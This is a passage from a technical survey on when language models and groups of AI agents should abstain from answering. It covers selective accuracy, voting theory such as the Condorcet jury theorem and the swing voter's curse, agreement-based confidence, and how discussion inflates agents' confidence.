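These benchmarks treat abstention as a sign that a model has recognized a problem. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that it can also be a habit triggered by the wording of the prompt. In a later revision of the paper, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems in which a statement is either true or false given some facts. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never correct. The averages work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

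| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 794 | 206 | 0 | 79% |
| With "Unknown" added | 595 | 60 | 345 | 91% |

Ling and colleagues emphasize the fall in right answers. When they removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, about 66% of the answers were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always described the question as unanswerable.

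Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect, so the word itself hardly matters. The models may still have been uncertain, however. One reply describes "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests that the model was using any available option to abstain.

Other results also suggest some real uncertainty. Models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps, although the rate could exceed 20% even on the easiest. They chose "Unknown" far more often on problems where it was the correct answer. When Ling and colleagues used a separate model to read the reasoning behind the unnecessary abstentions, they found that it had reached the right answer in 41% of cases but a wrong one in 37%.

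The table shows the same thing. Adding "Unknown" lost 199 right answers and avoided 146 errors, so the abstentions removed errors at a higher rate than random ones would have. On an exam that gives one point per right answer, they would raise the score only if the penalty for each error were more than about 1.4 points. The models were therefore abstaining selectively, but too readily for most purposes.

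### When forced answers are mostly wrong

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *CROSS-AGENT LEARNING SIGNALS ENABLE COORDINATED ROLE-DECOMPOSED LLM TRAINING*, report a much sharper difference between answered and abstained questions. Their system searches for documents and then either answers from them or replies "unknown". They compared its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy when they made it answer the rest. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

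| | Answered by choice | Abstained, then forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% right | 10.9% right |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% right | 12.9% right |

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap between this 11% and the 66% in the "Unknown" experiment. If a model knows a share k of the true-or-false answers and guesses the rest, it will be right on k + 0.5(1 − k) of them, which equals 66% when k is 32%. A blind guess at an open-ended search question is almost never right, so 11% is close to the share the model could really answer. It is therefore fairer to compare the 11% with roughly 32%.

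The tasks also differ in whether the model has the information it needs. A logic problem contains all of it, so more work or a lucky guess can produce the answer. If the search system finds no document that names a film's director, thinking longer about the documents won't supply the name.

Removing "Unknown" may also make the logic problems easier. A model that fails to prove a statement can then guess that it is false, because that is the only other option. With "Unknown" available, the same failure might mean that the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement, and "Unknown" is the correct answer to many problems in the full datasets.

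Training is another likely cause. Park and colleagues rewarded their models for replying "unknown" when the search had not found the answer and for answering correctly when it had. They also added irrelevant documents to adequate ones, so that the models learned not to abstain just because some documents were unhelpful. The models in the "Unknown" experiment had only their developers' general training. Ling and colleagues suggest that general training can reward abstention in the same way on impossible questions as on hard ones, which would teach a model to confuse the two.

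The two results are compatible if abstention carries some information about likely errors, but the point at which a model abstains depends on the task and its training. GPT-5.4-nano abstained too often on one true-or-false dataset, declining to answer 69% of the problems, but too little on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. There it abstained on under 6% when "Unknown" was an option and got about 44% wrong.

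The two experiments differ in models, questions, training and instructions, so no single explanation is established. Park and colleagues also required answers to match the reference wording exactly, so both of their accuracy figures are probably somewhat low.

### Stopping midway through the reasoning

A model can also abstain before it reaches an answer. Errors in long reasoning often become apparent only partway through, so deciding from the question alone would miss them, and waiting until the end would waste computation. Davidov and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of success after every token and stop the model when that chance falls too low.

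A small network makes this estimate from the model's internal activations. To train it, the researchers had the model finish many problems, marked each final answer right or wrong, and applied that label to every point in the reasoning. A correct intermediate step is therefore labeled wrong if the final answer is wrong.

The stopping rule is Chow's rule applied repeatedly. The model should stop when its estimated chance of success drops below r, the reward for abstaining. Suppose r is 0.4. A model might begin a problem with a 70% chance of success, fall to 50% after setting up the equations, and fall to 20% after a mistake. Continuing is then worth 0.2 points on average and stopping is worth 0.4, so the model stops. If it had decided from the question alone, it would have finished the problem, because its initial 70% chance was above r.

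Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are accurate, this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing or deciding before the start whether to abstain. It can do worse than checking only once, at some point after the start, because a model sometimes recovers from a mistake and the rule may stop it before it does.

The earlier OlympiadBench results showed large gains at 90% abstention. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, abstaining on just 10% of problems raised selective accuracy from 87–88% to 92% for both models. A network trained on either set of problems also beat every rival method on the other.

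Stopping early also saves computation. When models abstained, they did so on average in the first half of their reasoning. Deciding before reasoning begins saves more, but the gap narrows as models abstain more often. Dynamic abstention saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding beforehand at a 10% abstention rate, and 92–95% as many at a 90% rate.

Davidov and colleagues tested only two small models, mostly on mathematics problems with a known answer. Their method might help with reasoning models that express doubt and then answer anyway, because it doesn't rely on the model to act on that doubt. But the network would probably need to be trained on questions with missing details to catch them.

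### How current models score

Unlike AbstentionBench, the factual test from Artificial Analysis uses only questions that have answers. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points soon after the test launched, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 points on the original 6,000 questions from Jackson and colleagues.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The definitions of the scores make it possible to work out the other figures for two of these models:

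| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right in every 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives about 17 more wrong answers. It is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

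Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the three highest, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gives at least ten fewer right answers per 100 questions and two or three fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about four points.

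## Votes in which members may abstain

A member of a group can abstain while the others still produce an answer, or the whole group can return no answer because its members disagree. When only a member abstains, coverage stays at 100% and only the group's answer can change, whereas abstention by the whole group lowers coverage, just as it does for a single model.

### When a weaker member should not vote

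The classic argument for letting everyone vote is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the members err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. For example, if each member is right 70% of the time, a vote among three is right 78% of the time and a vote among seven is right 87% of the time. If each member's chance is below 50%, the vote becomes less accurate as the group grows. When each member is right 40% of the time, a vote among three is right only 35% of the time.

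The theorem assumes equally good members. When members are unequal, an extra vote can make the group less accurate. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, the strong agent is right on 900, but the two weak agents wrongly outvote it on about 182 of those. They also correctly outvote it on about 30 of the 100 questions it gets wrong. The majority is right on 900 − 182 + 30 = 748 questions, or 74.8%, compared with 90% for the strong agent alone, so the weak agents should abstain.

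If the other two are right 80% of the time, they spoil only 36 right answers and rescue 64 wrong ones. The majority is right 92.8% of the time, so now they should vote. The break-even point is 75%. In general, if the strong agent is right with probability P and each of the others with probability q, the others should vote when

q/(1 − q) > √(P/(1 − P)).

If one of three agents is right 99% of the time, the other two need to be right about 91% of the time for their votes to help. Chow's rule doesn't determine whether a member should vote, because the group answers even if that member abstains. The member has to compare the group's decision with and without its vote. An answer that is 90% likely to be right may therefore be worth giving alone but not worth adding to a vote.

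The members also have to coordinate. If only one of the two 55% agents abstains, the remaining two votes can tie. With a coin toss to break ties, the group is right 72.5% of the time, which is worse than when all three vote. If both abstain, the group's accuracy is 15 points higher than when all three vote. A designer who controls all the agents can remove both.

### The swing voter's curse

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, showed that a poorly informed voter can have a reason to abstain even when voting takes no effort or money. In their model of a two-candidate election, some voters know which candidate is better for everyone and others don't. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and an uninformed voter's vote is most likely to do so when informed voters are on the other side.

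For example, in a committee of three, two members each have a 50% chance of knowing the right answer and abstain when they don't know it. The third has a hunch that is right 60% of the time, and a coin toss breaks ties. If the third member abstains, the committee is right 87.5% of the time, because a coin toss decides only the 25% of cases in which neither of the other two knows the answer.

If the third member votes, the hunch replaces the coin toss when neither colleague knows the answer, which adds 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. But in half of all cases exactly one colleague knows the answer. The hunch is wrong in 40% of those cases and creates a tie, and the coin toss that breaks the tie gives the wrong answer half the time. This loses 10 points, so accuracy falls from 87.5% to 80% overall. Voting on the hunch would help only if it were right more than 75% of the time. This is why,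 in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, many people abstain even though each would rather vote for one candidate than the other. The name "swing voter's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

The conclusion changes if some voters are partisans, who support one side regardless of the facts. Suppose a committee has one partisan who always votes for A, one member who knows the right answer, and one who doesn't. If the uninformed member abstains, the committee ties whenever B is right. If the uninformed member always votes for B, that vote cancels the partisan's, and the informed member decides every question correctly. So an uninformed member can sometimes help by voting, but only if they know how the others are biased.

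### Do people abstain when they should?

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first laboratory test of this theory. According to Houser, Morton and Stratman, the experimenters chose one of two jars at random. One held three red balls and nine white ones, and the other held three yellow balls and nine white ones. A voter who draws a red or yellow ball knows which jar it is, but one who draws a white ball learns nothing. If each voter draws once, a quarter of them on average learn which jar it is.

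The researchers varied the size of the electorate, the share of partisans and the initial probability of each jar. Voters behaved as if they knew of the curse and adjusted for it, though incompletely and to different degrees. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of group decisions were close to the theory's predictions.

People may find it harder to judge when to abstain if they don't know how good their information is. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, compared voting by everyone with systems that let members abstain or hand their vote to an expert. In the first of two experiments, participants knew how accurate their own information was, and they abstained at about the rate the theory recommends. The differences in group accuracy were small and not statistically significant, so the researchers resampled the 240 group decisions more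 than 100,000 times. When allowing abstention changed the outcome, the vote by everyone was right only slightly more than a third of the time.

In the second experiment, participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether the coherent ones were moving left or right. They had only a vague sense of their own accuracy. This time voting by everyone did best, voting with abstention did slightly worse, and delegating votes to experts did worst. In the first experiment, participants had also delegated two to three times as often as the theory recommends, which discarded too much independent information.

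Mooers and colleagues also prove that the option to abstain doesn't always help, even if everyone uses it strategically. Some groups are more accurate when everyone votes than in any equilibrium where some members abstain, because a weak but independent vote still contains information that abstaining discards.

### Casting part of a vote

A member with several votes can avoid this loss by casting only some of them. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, studies this for online organizations whose members hold different numbers of voting tokens. He starts from a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush, which gives the best weight for each vote when members err independently:

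w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The weights are about 0.2 for 55%, 1.4 for 80% and 2.2 for 90%. These weights explain the earlier three-agent example. Two members at 55% should never outvote the one at 90%, because their combined weight is only 0.4. Two at 80% should, because their combined weight is 2.8.

Strnad proves that members can reach the best possible group decision if each casts votes in proportion to their weight and abstains with the rest. Suppose five members have 100 votes each, and one is right 80% of the time while the other four are right 65% of the time.

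| Rule | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the strongest member votes | 80.0% |
| Everyone casts 100 votes | 81.1% |
| The strongest casts 100 votes, the others 45 each | 82.4% |

Under the last rule, the four weaker members override the strongest only if they all agree. This is impossible to arrange if each member can only cast a full vote or none.

The result requires each member to know exactly how often it is right and to want the group to be right. Members also have to agree on how many votes to cast per unit of weight. Strnad acknowledges that calculating the ideal number would require knowing everyone's competence, but any sufficiently cautious number works equally well. The problem is simpler for a group of AI agents because a program that collects the answers can apply the weights, though it still needs good estimates of each agent's accuracy.

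### Agents that learn their own reliability

In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) extends the jury theorem to agents that estimate their accuracy from experience. Each agent has a fixed but unknown chance of being right on a random question with two possible answers. It answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether it was right, which improves its estimate of its accuracy without changing the accuracy itself.

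The agent's belief about its accuracy follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. A right answer adds 1 to the distribution's first parameter, α, and a wrong answer adds 1 to its second, β. With α = β = 1, every level of accuracy is equally plausible. As the agent answers more questions, the distribution narrows around the share it has answered correctly.

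The agent then calculates its confidence, the probability that its accuracy exceeds 50%. It votes on the final question only if this confidence exceeds a set threshold. An agent that starts at α = β = 1 and gets three answers right and two wrong has a Beta(4, 3) distribution and a confidence of about 66%. It would vote if the threshold were 50% but not if it were 75%. One more right answer would raise its confidence to about 77%, above the 75% threshold.

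Karge derives a minimum for the group's chance of reaching the right answer. If pᵢ is agent i's accuracy, vᵢ is the probability that it votes, and T is the number of rounds including the final vote, the chance is at least

1 − exp(−M²/2S),

where M = Σ(2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ and S = Σ[(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4].

M is the expected number of votes for the right answer minus the expected number for the wrong one. Excluding agents that are usually wrong increases M, and excluding good agents reduces it. Karge also proves that accuracy approaches 100% in very large groups, provided the agents' average accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount and the threshold leaves every competent agent a reasonable chance of voting.

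In the simulations, half of the agents were right 75% of the time and half 35% of the time, and they had 19 practice rounds. With a threshold of 50%, an agent starting at α = β = 1 votes if it got at least ten practice questions right. About 99% of the better agents and about 9% of the worse ones vote. For a group of 50, a normal approximation puts the majority's accuracy at about 99%, compared with 73% if everyone votes.

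The formula guarantees only about 17% for the same group. This is a worst-case limit, and Karge's simulated results were far above it. The limit falls to about 7% with 99 practice rounds, even though the agents would then know their own reliability better. It is therefore of little use for predicting how well a group of this size would do.

In Karge's simulation of 50 agents, accuracy fell once the threshold was too strict for even the better agents to pass. The calculation shows that at a threshold of 99%, an agent needs at least 15 right answers out of 19, which fewer than half of the better agents manage. At 99.9% it needs 17, and only 11% of the better agents pass, which leaves about three voters on average and a 5% chance that nobody votes. The filter was less sensitive to bad starting beliefs. When Karge made the better agents start out pessimistic and the worse ones optimistic, filtering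 still beat letting everyone vote over most of the range.

Karge tested the theorem only by simulation and left tests with language models for future work. The theorem assumes that agents err independently, which language models probably would not, especially if they were copies of one model. The filter also admits or excludes each member for all questions at once. A language model that is right 75% of the time would therefore vote on every question or on none, even though it may be almost certain of some answers and guessing at others.

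### When voting has a cost

Members may also abstain because voting takes effort or money. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies voters who each support one of two options and vote only if the cost is below their estimated chance of deciding the result.

If voters correctly estimate the chance that their own vote will decide the result, turnout collapses in a large electorate. The chance of a tie shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n voters when the two sides are expected to be level, and much faster when they are not. Only people who lose nothing by voting still vote, and they may not be representative. Suppose 60 of 100 people support the better option and 40 support the worse one. If only five of the 60 and ten of the 40 lose nothing by voting, the worse option wins 10 to 5.

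Real turnout is higher than this, so Meir and Ghalme also consider voters who think their vote matters whenever the race looks close, however large the electorate. This produces stable outcomes in which many people vote and the two sides are nearly tied. As the number of voters, n, grows, the more popular option becomes almost certain to win only if its expected lead shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, which is roughly the size of random variation in the result (about one percentage point for 10,000 voters). If the lead shrinks faster, the option's chance of winning approaches 50%. If the lead shrinks at the same rate, that chance levels off, at about 95% in one of their examples.

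These voters abstain because voting is a burden, while the swing voter abstains out of doubt about their own competence. Meir and Ghalme point out that making people feel more influential is less likely to reduce abstention caused by doubt. For AI agents, the burden is mainly computation. If the agents that vote are those that need the least computation, there is no reason to expect them to be the most accurate.

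### Agreement as a confidence score

To decide whether the group itself should abstain, an operator can measure its confidence by the share of members that give the same answer. This is useful because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so members that know the answer will agree, while members that make unrelated mistakes will often give different answers.

Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time on questions with five options, and the group answers only when they agree.

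| How the agents err | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with errors spread over four wrong options | 40% | 90% |
| Independently, but always choosing the same wrong option | 52% | 69% |
| As perfect copies of each other | 100% | 60% |

Each agent's accuracy is the same in all three rows. When the agents' errors are more alike, the group answers more questions, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Discussion can also make the agents' answers more alike, so this score is easiest to interpret when they answer separately.

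Requiring agreement also works poorly when members differ greatly in accuracy. In the earlier group with one agent at 90% and two at 55%, all three agree on only 29% of questions, and they are right on 93% of those. The strong agent alone would answer every question with 90% accuracy, so requiring the weak agents to agree raises accuracy on answered questions by three points but lowers coverage by 71 points.

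### A panel of four models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how well agreement works with four language models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once without seeing the others' work. The table compares giving the most common answer to every question with answering only when all four models agreed. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with up to ten options per question.

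| | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage when unanimous | Selective accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On the 500 problems in MATH-500, requiring all four models to agree removes nearly all the errors. The panel gives 20 fewer wrong answers, but also 55 fewer right ones. Requiring only three models to agree avoids 15 errors and loses 14 right answers. Moving from there to unanimity avoids five more errors but loses another 41 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

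The same method works for programs. Because programs that look different can do the same thing, Liu ran the models' programs on a shared set of inputs and counted them as agreeing if they produced identical outputs. All the programs agreed on 147 of 164 programming problems, and 95.2% of the programs chosen for those problems passed the tests. On the other 17, 52.9% passed.

On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were often wrong, and no stricter level of agreement was available. The GPQA result rests on only 26 unanimous answers, of which 20 (77%) were marked correct, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 89%. Liu found that two of the six answers marked wrong were correct but formatted differently from the official answers. Counting them as correct raises the accuracy to 85% (22 of 26).

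Models like these usually score much higher on GPQA and MMLU-Pro than the panel did here, so faulty marking may have affected other questions too. If so, the panel's unanimous answers were more reliable than the table suggests.

### Errors that the models share

Liu defines the "shared-error floor" as the share of questions on which every member gives the same wrong answer. It was 3% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. No threshold on agreement can catch these errors, or the unanimous wrong answers on MedQA.

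Chance alone cannot explain the MMLU-Pro result. If all four models were wrong and chose at random among nine wrong options, they would pick the same one about once in 729 questions. Liu counted 143 unanimous wrong answers in 1,000 questions. The models must have tended to choose the same wrong options, unless many of the official answers or marks were wrong.

The four remaining GPQA errors show how models can make the same mistake. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the official answer was the same energy per gram. In another, they all linked a faint absorption line to hydrogen, its textbook explanation, while the official answer was the cold gas between the stars. In a third, about a particle accelerator, they all made the same assumption and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

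Liu's formula estimates how often this should happen in a panel of M models:

floor = sᴹ × (chance that all M models are wrong).

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one popular wrong answer. Suppose each of four models is wrong 30% of the time. If they erred independently, all four would be wrong on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of questions. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because some questions are hard for all of them. In Liu's model, once one is wrong, the second is wrong 65% of the time. If both are wrong, the third is wrong 77% of the time, and if all three are, the fourth is wrong 82.5% of the time. The chance that all four are wrong becomes

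0.3 × 0.65 × 0.767 × 0.825 ≈ 12.3%.

If s is 0.7, the panel is unanimously wrong on about 3.0% of questions, compared with 0.2% if the errors were independent. A fifth model of the same kind would lower the 3.0% only to about 1.8%, and the panel would also agree less often on right answers.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Liu measured average correlations of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different developers. Mixing models from different developers therefore helps, but they still tend to fail on the same questions. Estimating the formula's inputs takes a few hundred questions with known answers. A version of the formula that allows several popular wrong answers predicted the floor on seven benchmarks with an average error of 0.9 percentage points.

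Correlated errors also undermine votes in which the group always answers. Strnad gives an example with 3,000 members who are each right 52.5% of the time and one who is right 73.1% of the time. If they all err independently, a weighted vote is right 99.7% of the time. If the 3,000 all rely on the same internet post, they vote the same way and outvote the better member, and accuracy falls to 52.5%. With the weights from Strnad's formula, 11 members relying on the same post are enough to outvote the better member.

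A more varied panel can be more accurate, but its agreement can be a worse guide to when to abstain. On AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from a single model, averaged over the same four models. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate, but agreement among one model's answers was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher.

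The strongest member may also do better alone. Liu notes that a vote doesn't beat the best model when the members are very unequal. On AIME-2024, the four models together got 70% right, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%. The difference is only two problems, but it fits the earlier example in which the weaker agents should have abstained.

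## How discussion turns abstentions into answers

Agents that would each abstain on a question alone may answer it after discussing it. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Discussion makes agents' positions converge.
2. Agents become more confident when others agree with them.
3. Systems abstain when confidence is low or when agents disagree.

If all three hold, discussion reduces abstention, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate. A group that abstains when its members disagree would abstain less often even if nobody's confidence changed, because one agent switching its answer can be enough for the group to answer.

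### Counting the same evidence three times

Suppose three agents have to choose between two answers, A and B, that seem equally likely at first. All three then read the same document, which makes each 60% sure of A. Their threshold for answering is 75%, so each abstains. When they discuss the question, they learn that all three lean toward A.

An agent that treats the other two opinions as independent evidence will become more confident. At 60%, the odds in favor of A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each independent opinion of the same strength multiplies the odds by 1.5, so three opinions give

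1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375,

which is a probability of 3.375/4.375, or 77%. All three agents now pass the threshold and answer. But they have only one document between them, so A still has a 60% chance of being right.

If each agent had read a different document, and the documents' errors were unrelated, the 77% would be correct and answering would be justified. Agents with separate evidence would also agree less often. All three would lean toward the right answer on 21.6% of questions and toward the wrong one on 6.4%. On the rest they would split two to one, which leaves the majority's answer at 60%, so they would still abstain. Over 1,000 questions, with the penalty of 3 points per error that matches a 75% threshold, the results are:

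| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| After discussion, separate evidence | 280 | 216 | 64 | 77% | 24 |
| After discussion, same evidence counted three times | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% | −600 |

In this example, if the agents have the same evidence on more than about 4% of questions and cannot tell which ones, a unanimous answer is less than 75% likely to be right.

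### Do agents converge?

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used language-model agents to recreate 100 human group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion. Shao ran the same DeepSeek model in both an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode.

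All members ended with the same answer in 24% of the human groups, compared with 86% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Much of that gap came from the roughly one-fifth of human participants who posted nothing. The records kept their last selection, which could prevent a unanimous result. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, the rate of full agreement was 51% for people, 85% for chat agents and 96% for reasoning agents. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the main results, but a comparison based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps.

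The high agreement did not depend on the agents recognizing a famous puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another to test whether discussion caused the agreement, which a comparison with people can't show. In chat mode, the rate of full agreement was 31% with the messages hidden and 87% with them visible. In reasoning mode, it was 91% and 100%. Discussion accounts for most of the agreement among chat agents, while reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer without it. All the agents had to choose a final set of cards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have abstained.

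Models differ widely in how often they adopt a wrong answer from their peers. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, gave models factual questions that they could answer correctly alone, then showed them the same wrong answer from three scripted peers. The share of agents that adopted the wrong answer was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. A larger majority did not always increase this share, which was only 8% for Gemma with five peers.

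When Ni and Zou hid each Qwen3.5-4B agent's own earlier answer by replacing it in the transcript with "(answer submitted)", the share of agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. An agent that abstained in the first round has no earlier answer to see, so it may also be easier to sway than one that answered. This is an inference, because none of the agents in this experiment began by abstaining.

An agent that adopts its peers' answer hasn't necessarily changed its mind. One question was about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and the peers answered "Rome". Nobody mentioned Spain, but a model needs to identify Spain to get to Madrid. Ni and Zou looked for this unspoken step in the models' internal activations as the models began their second answer. They counted how often the word for it was among the 100 words that the activations most strongly pointed to, and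 compared that with the count for an unrelated place or institution.

Among agents that had given in, the original step appeared more often than the unrelated one by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points in three of the models. In Llama the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the agent's earlier answer was hidden. A group can therefore look unanimous while some members still carry traces of a different answer. Those traces may not be beliefs, since strengthening them brought back the original answer only in the two Qwen models.

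### Conformity without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether conformity requires other agents. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions, inserted six lines of text supporting a wrong option, and asked again. In one version, the lines read "The answer is B" with no speaker named. The other versions attributed the same answer to people or experts.

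The table shows how often models dropped an answer that had been right.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers dropped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

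Naming ordinary speakers added nothing, but the expert panel added about 13 percentage points. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the models dropped only 15% of their right answers, so they were not simply copying any letter they saw.

This is an objection to calling the effect social, but a much weaker one to the premise that discussion makes agents converge, because agents in a discussion read one another's answers, and the text alone is enough to change their answers. Still, researchers who find that agents follow a majority should not attribute the whole effect to the presence of other agents.

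Hu and Qu also found signs that models treat repeated text as evidence. In a separate test, two of the models dropped 75% of their right answers after seeing six identical lines with no speaker, compared with 63% when six different people each gave the wrong answer once. They dropped about 99% when a preface attributed the lines to an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52% when it described them as an unrelated random string. If models give repetition as much weight as independent opinions, they will make the same mistake as the three agents who shared one document.

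### Does confidence rise?

When models in Hu and Qu's experiment switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the average probability they gave the wrong answer rose from about 6% to 92%. A system that abstains below 75% confidence would return most of these wrong answers.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured confidence in actual discussions. Groups of three, five or seven open models answered questions from medicine, finance, ethics and other fields. In the first round, each agent worked alone and gave an answer and a confidence score. In later rounds, the agents saw one another's answers, scores and explanations, and could revise their own. The table gives their average confidence, with the first-round figures calculated by subtracting the reported rise.

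| Discussions whose final answer was | First round | Final round | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6% | 93.1% | 5.5 points |
| Wrong | 78.9% | 89.3% | 10.5 points |

Confidence rose about twice as much when the group ended up wrong as when it ended up right. Before discussion, a threshold of 85% lies between the two averages, so it would tend to accept right answers and withhold wrong ones. After discussion, both averages are above 85%. The larger rise in groups that ended up wrong may be partly because their agents started with lower confidence and had more room to rise. The figures also don't separate the effect of discussion from that of answering a second time.

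Agents could deserve more confidence after a discussion if they had pooled what they knew, but they sometimes fail to share or use relevant facts. Pitre and colleagues used language models to label what went wrong in 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer. In 300 of them (9%), agents ignored a relevant document or tool result or never shared it with the agents who needed it.

Agents were more likely to ignore evidence after they had agreed too early, which the researchers call premature consensus. They then ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.8 times the rate in comparable discussions, and a correction in 16.5%, 1.6 times the usual rate. Ignored evidence also tended to precede early agreement, so it's unclear which causes the other. Either way, the group may have ignored evidence that would have given it a reason to abstain.

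Discussion can make models more confident even when they disagree. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned language models to opposite sides of policy debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although the two sides' estimates should average about 50%. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate above 75%.

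In another version, identical copies of a model debated each other and were told that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning. Their average estimate of that chance started at 50% but rose to 57.1%. These numbers measure confidence in winning the debate rather than confidence that an answer is right, and a model could reasonably expect to win while defending a weak position. Still, the results suggest that arguing for a position may raise confidence even without agreement from others.

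People show a similar pattern. In two of the studies in Heath and Gonzalez's *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (1995), people predicted sports results, and discussing their predictions with others made them more confident but no more accurate. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that explaining a choice to someone else makes people surer of it.

Discussion sometimes raises confidence and accuracy together. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models worked on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One answered, the other checked the answer, and they debated it if they disagreed. Confidence rose sharply when they reached agreement, and accuracy rose by 5 percentage points for one model and 9 for the other. The confidence scores were still of limited use, because the first model was instructed to be confident, neither model ever reported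 less than 60%, and before debating they were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

### From confidence to answers

Whether higher confidence reduces abstention depends on whether code or the model itself applies the threshold. If code withholds every answer with confidence below 75%, it will release an answer whose confidence rises from 70% to 80%. If the model decides, higher confidence is less certain to reduce abstention. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4o's decisions to abstain did depend on its confidence, but Moon's small models responded far more to the wording of the instructions than to the stated threshold.

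An operator can also adjust the threshold. If discussion raised every score by ten points, raising the threshold from 75% to 85% would restore the same abstentions. This works less well when discussion raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, the difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8, which makes it harder for any threshold to separate them.

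### Counting abstentions before and after

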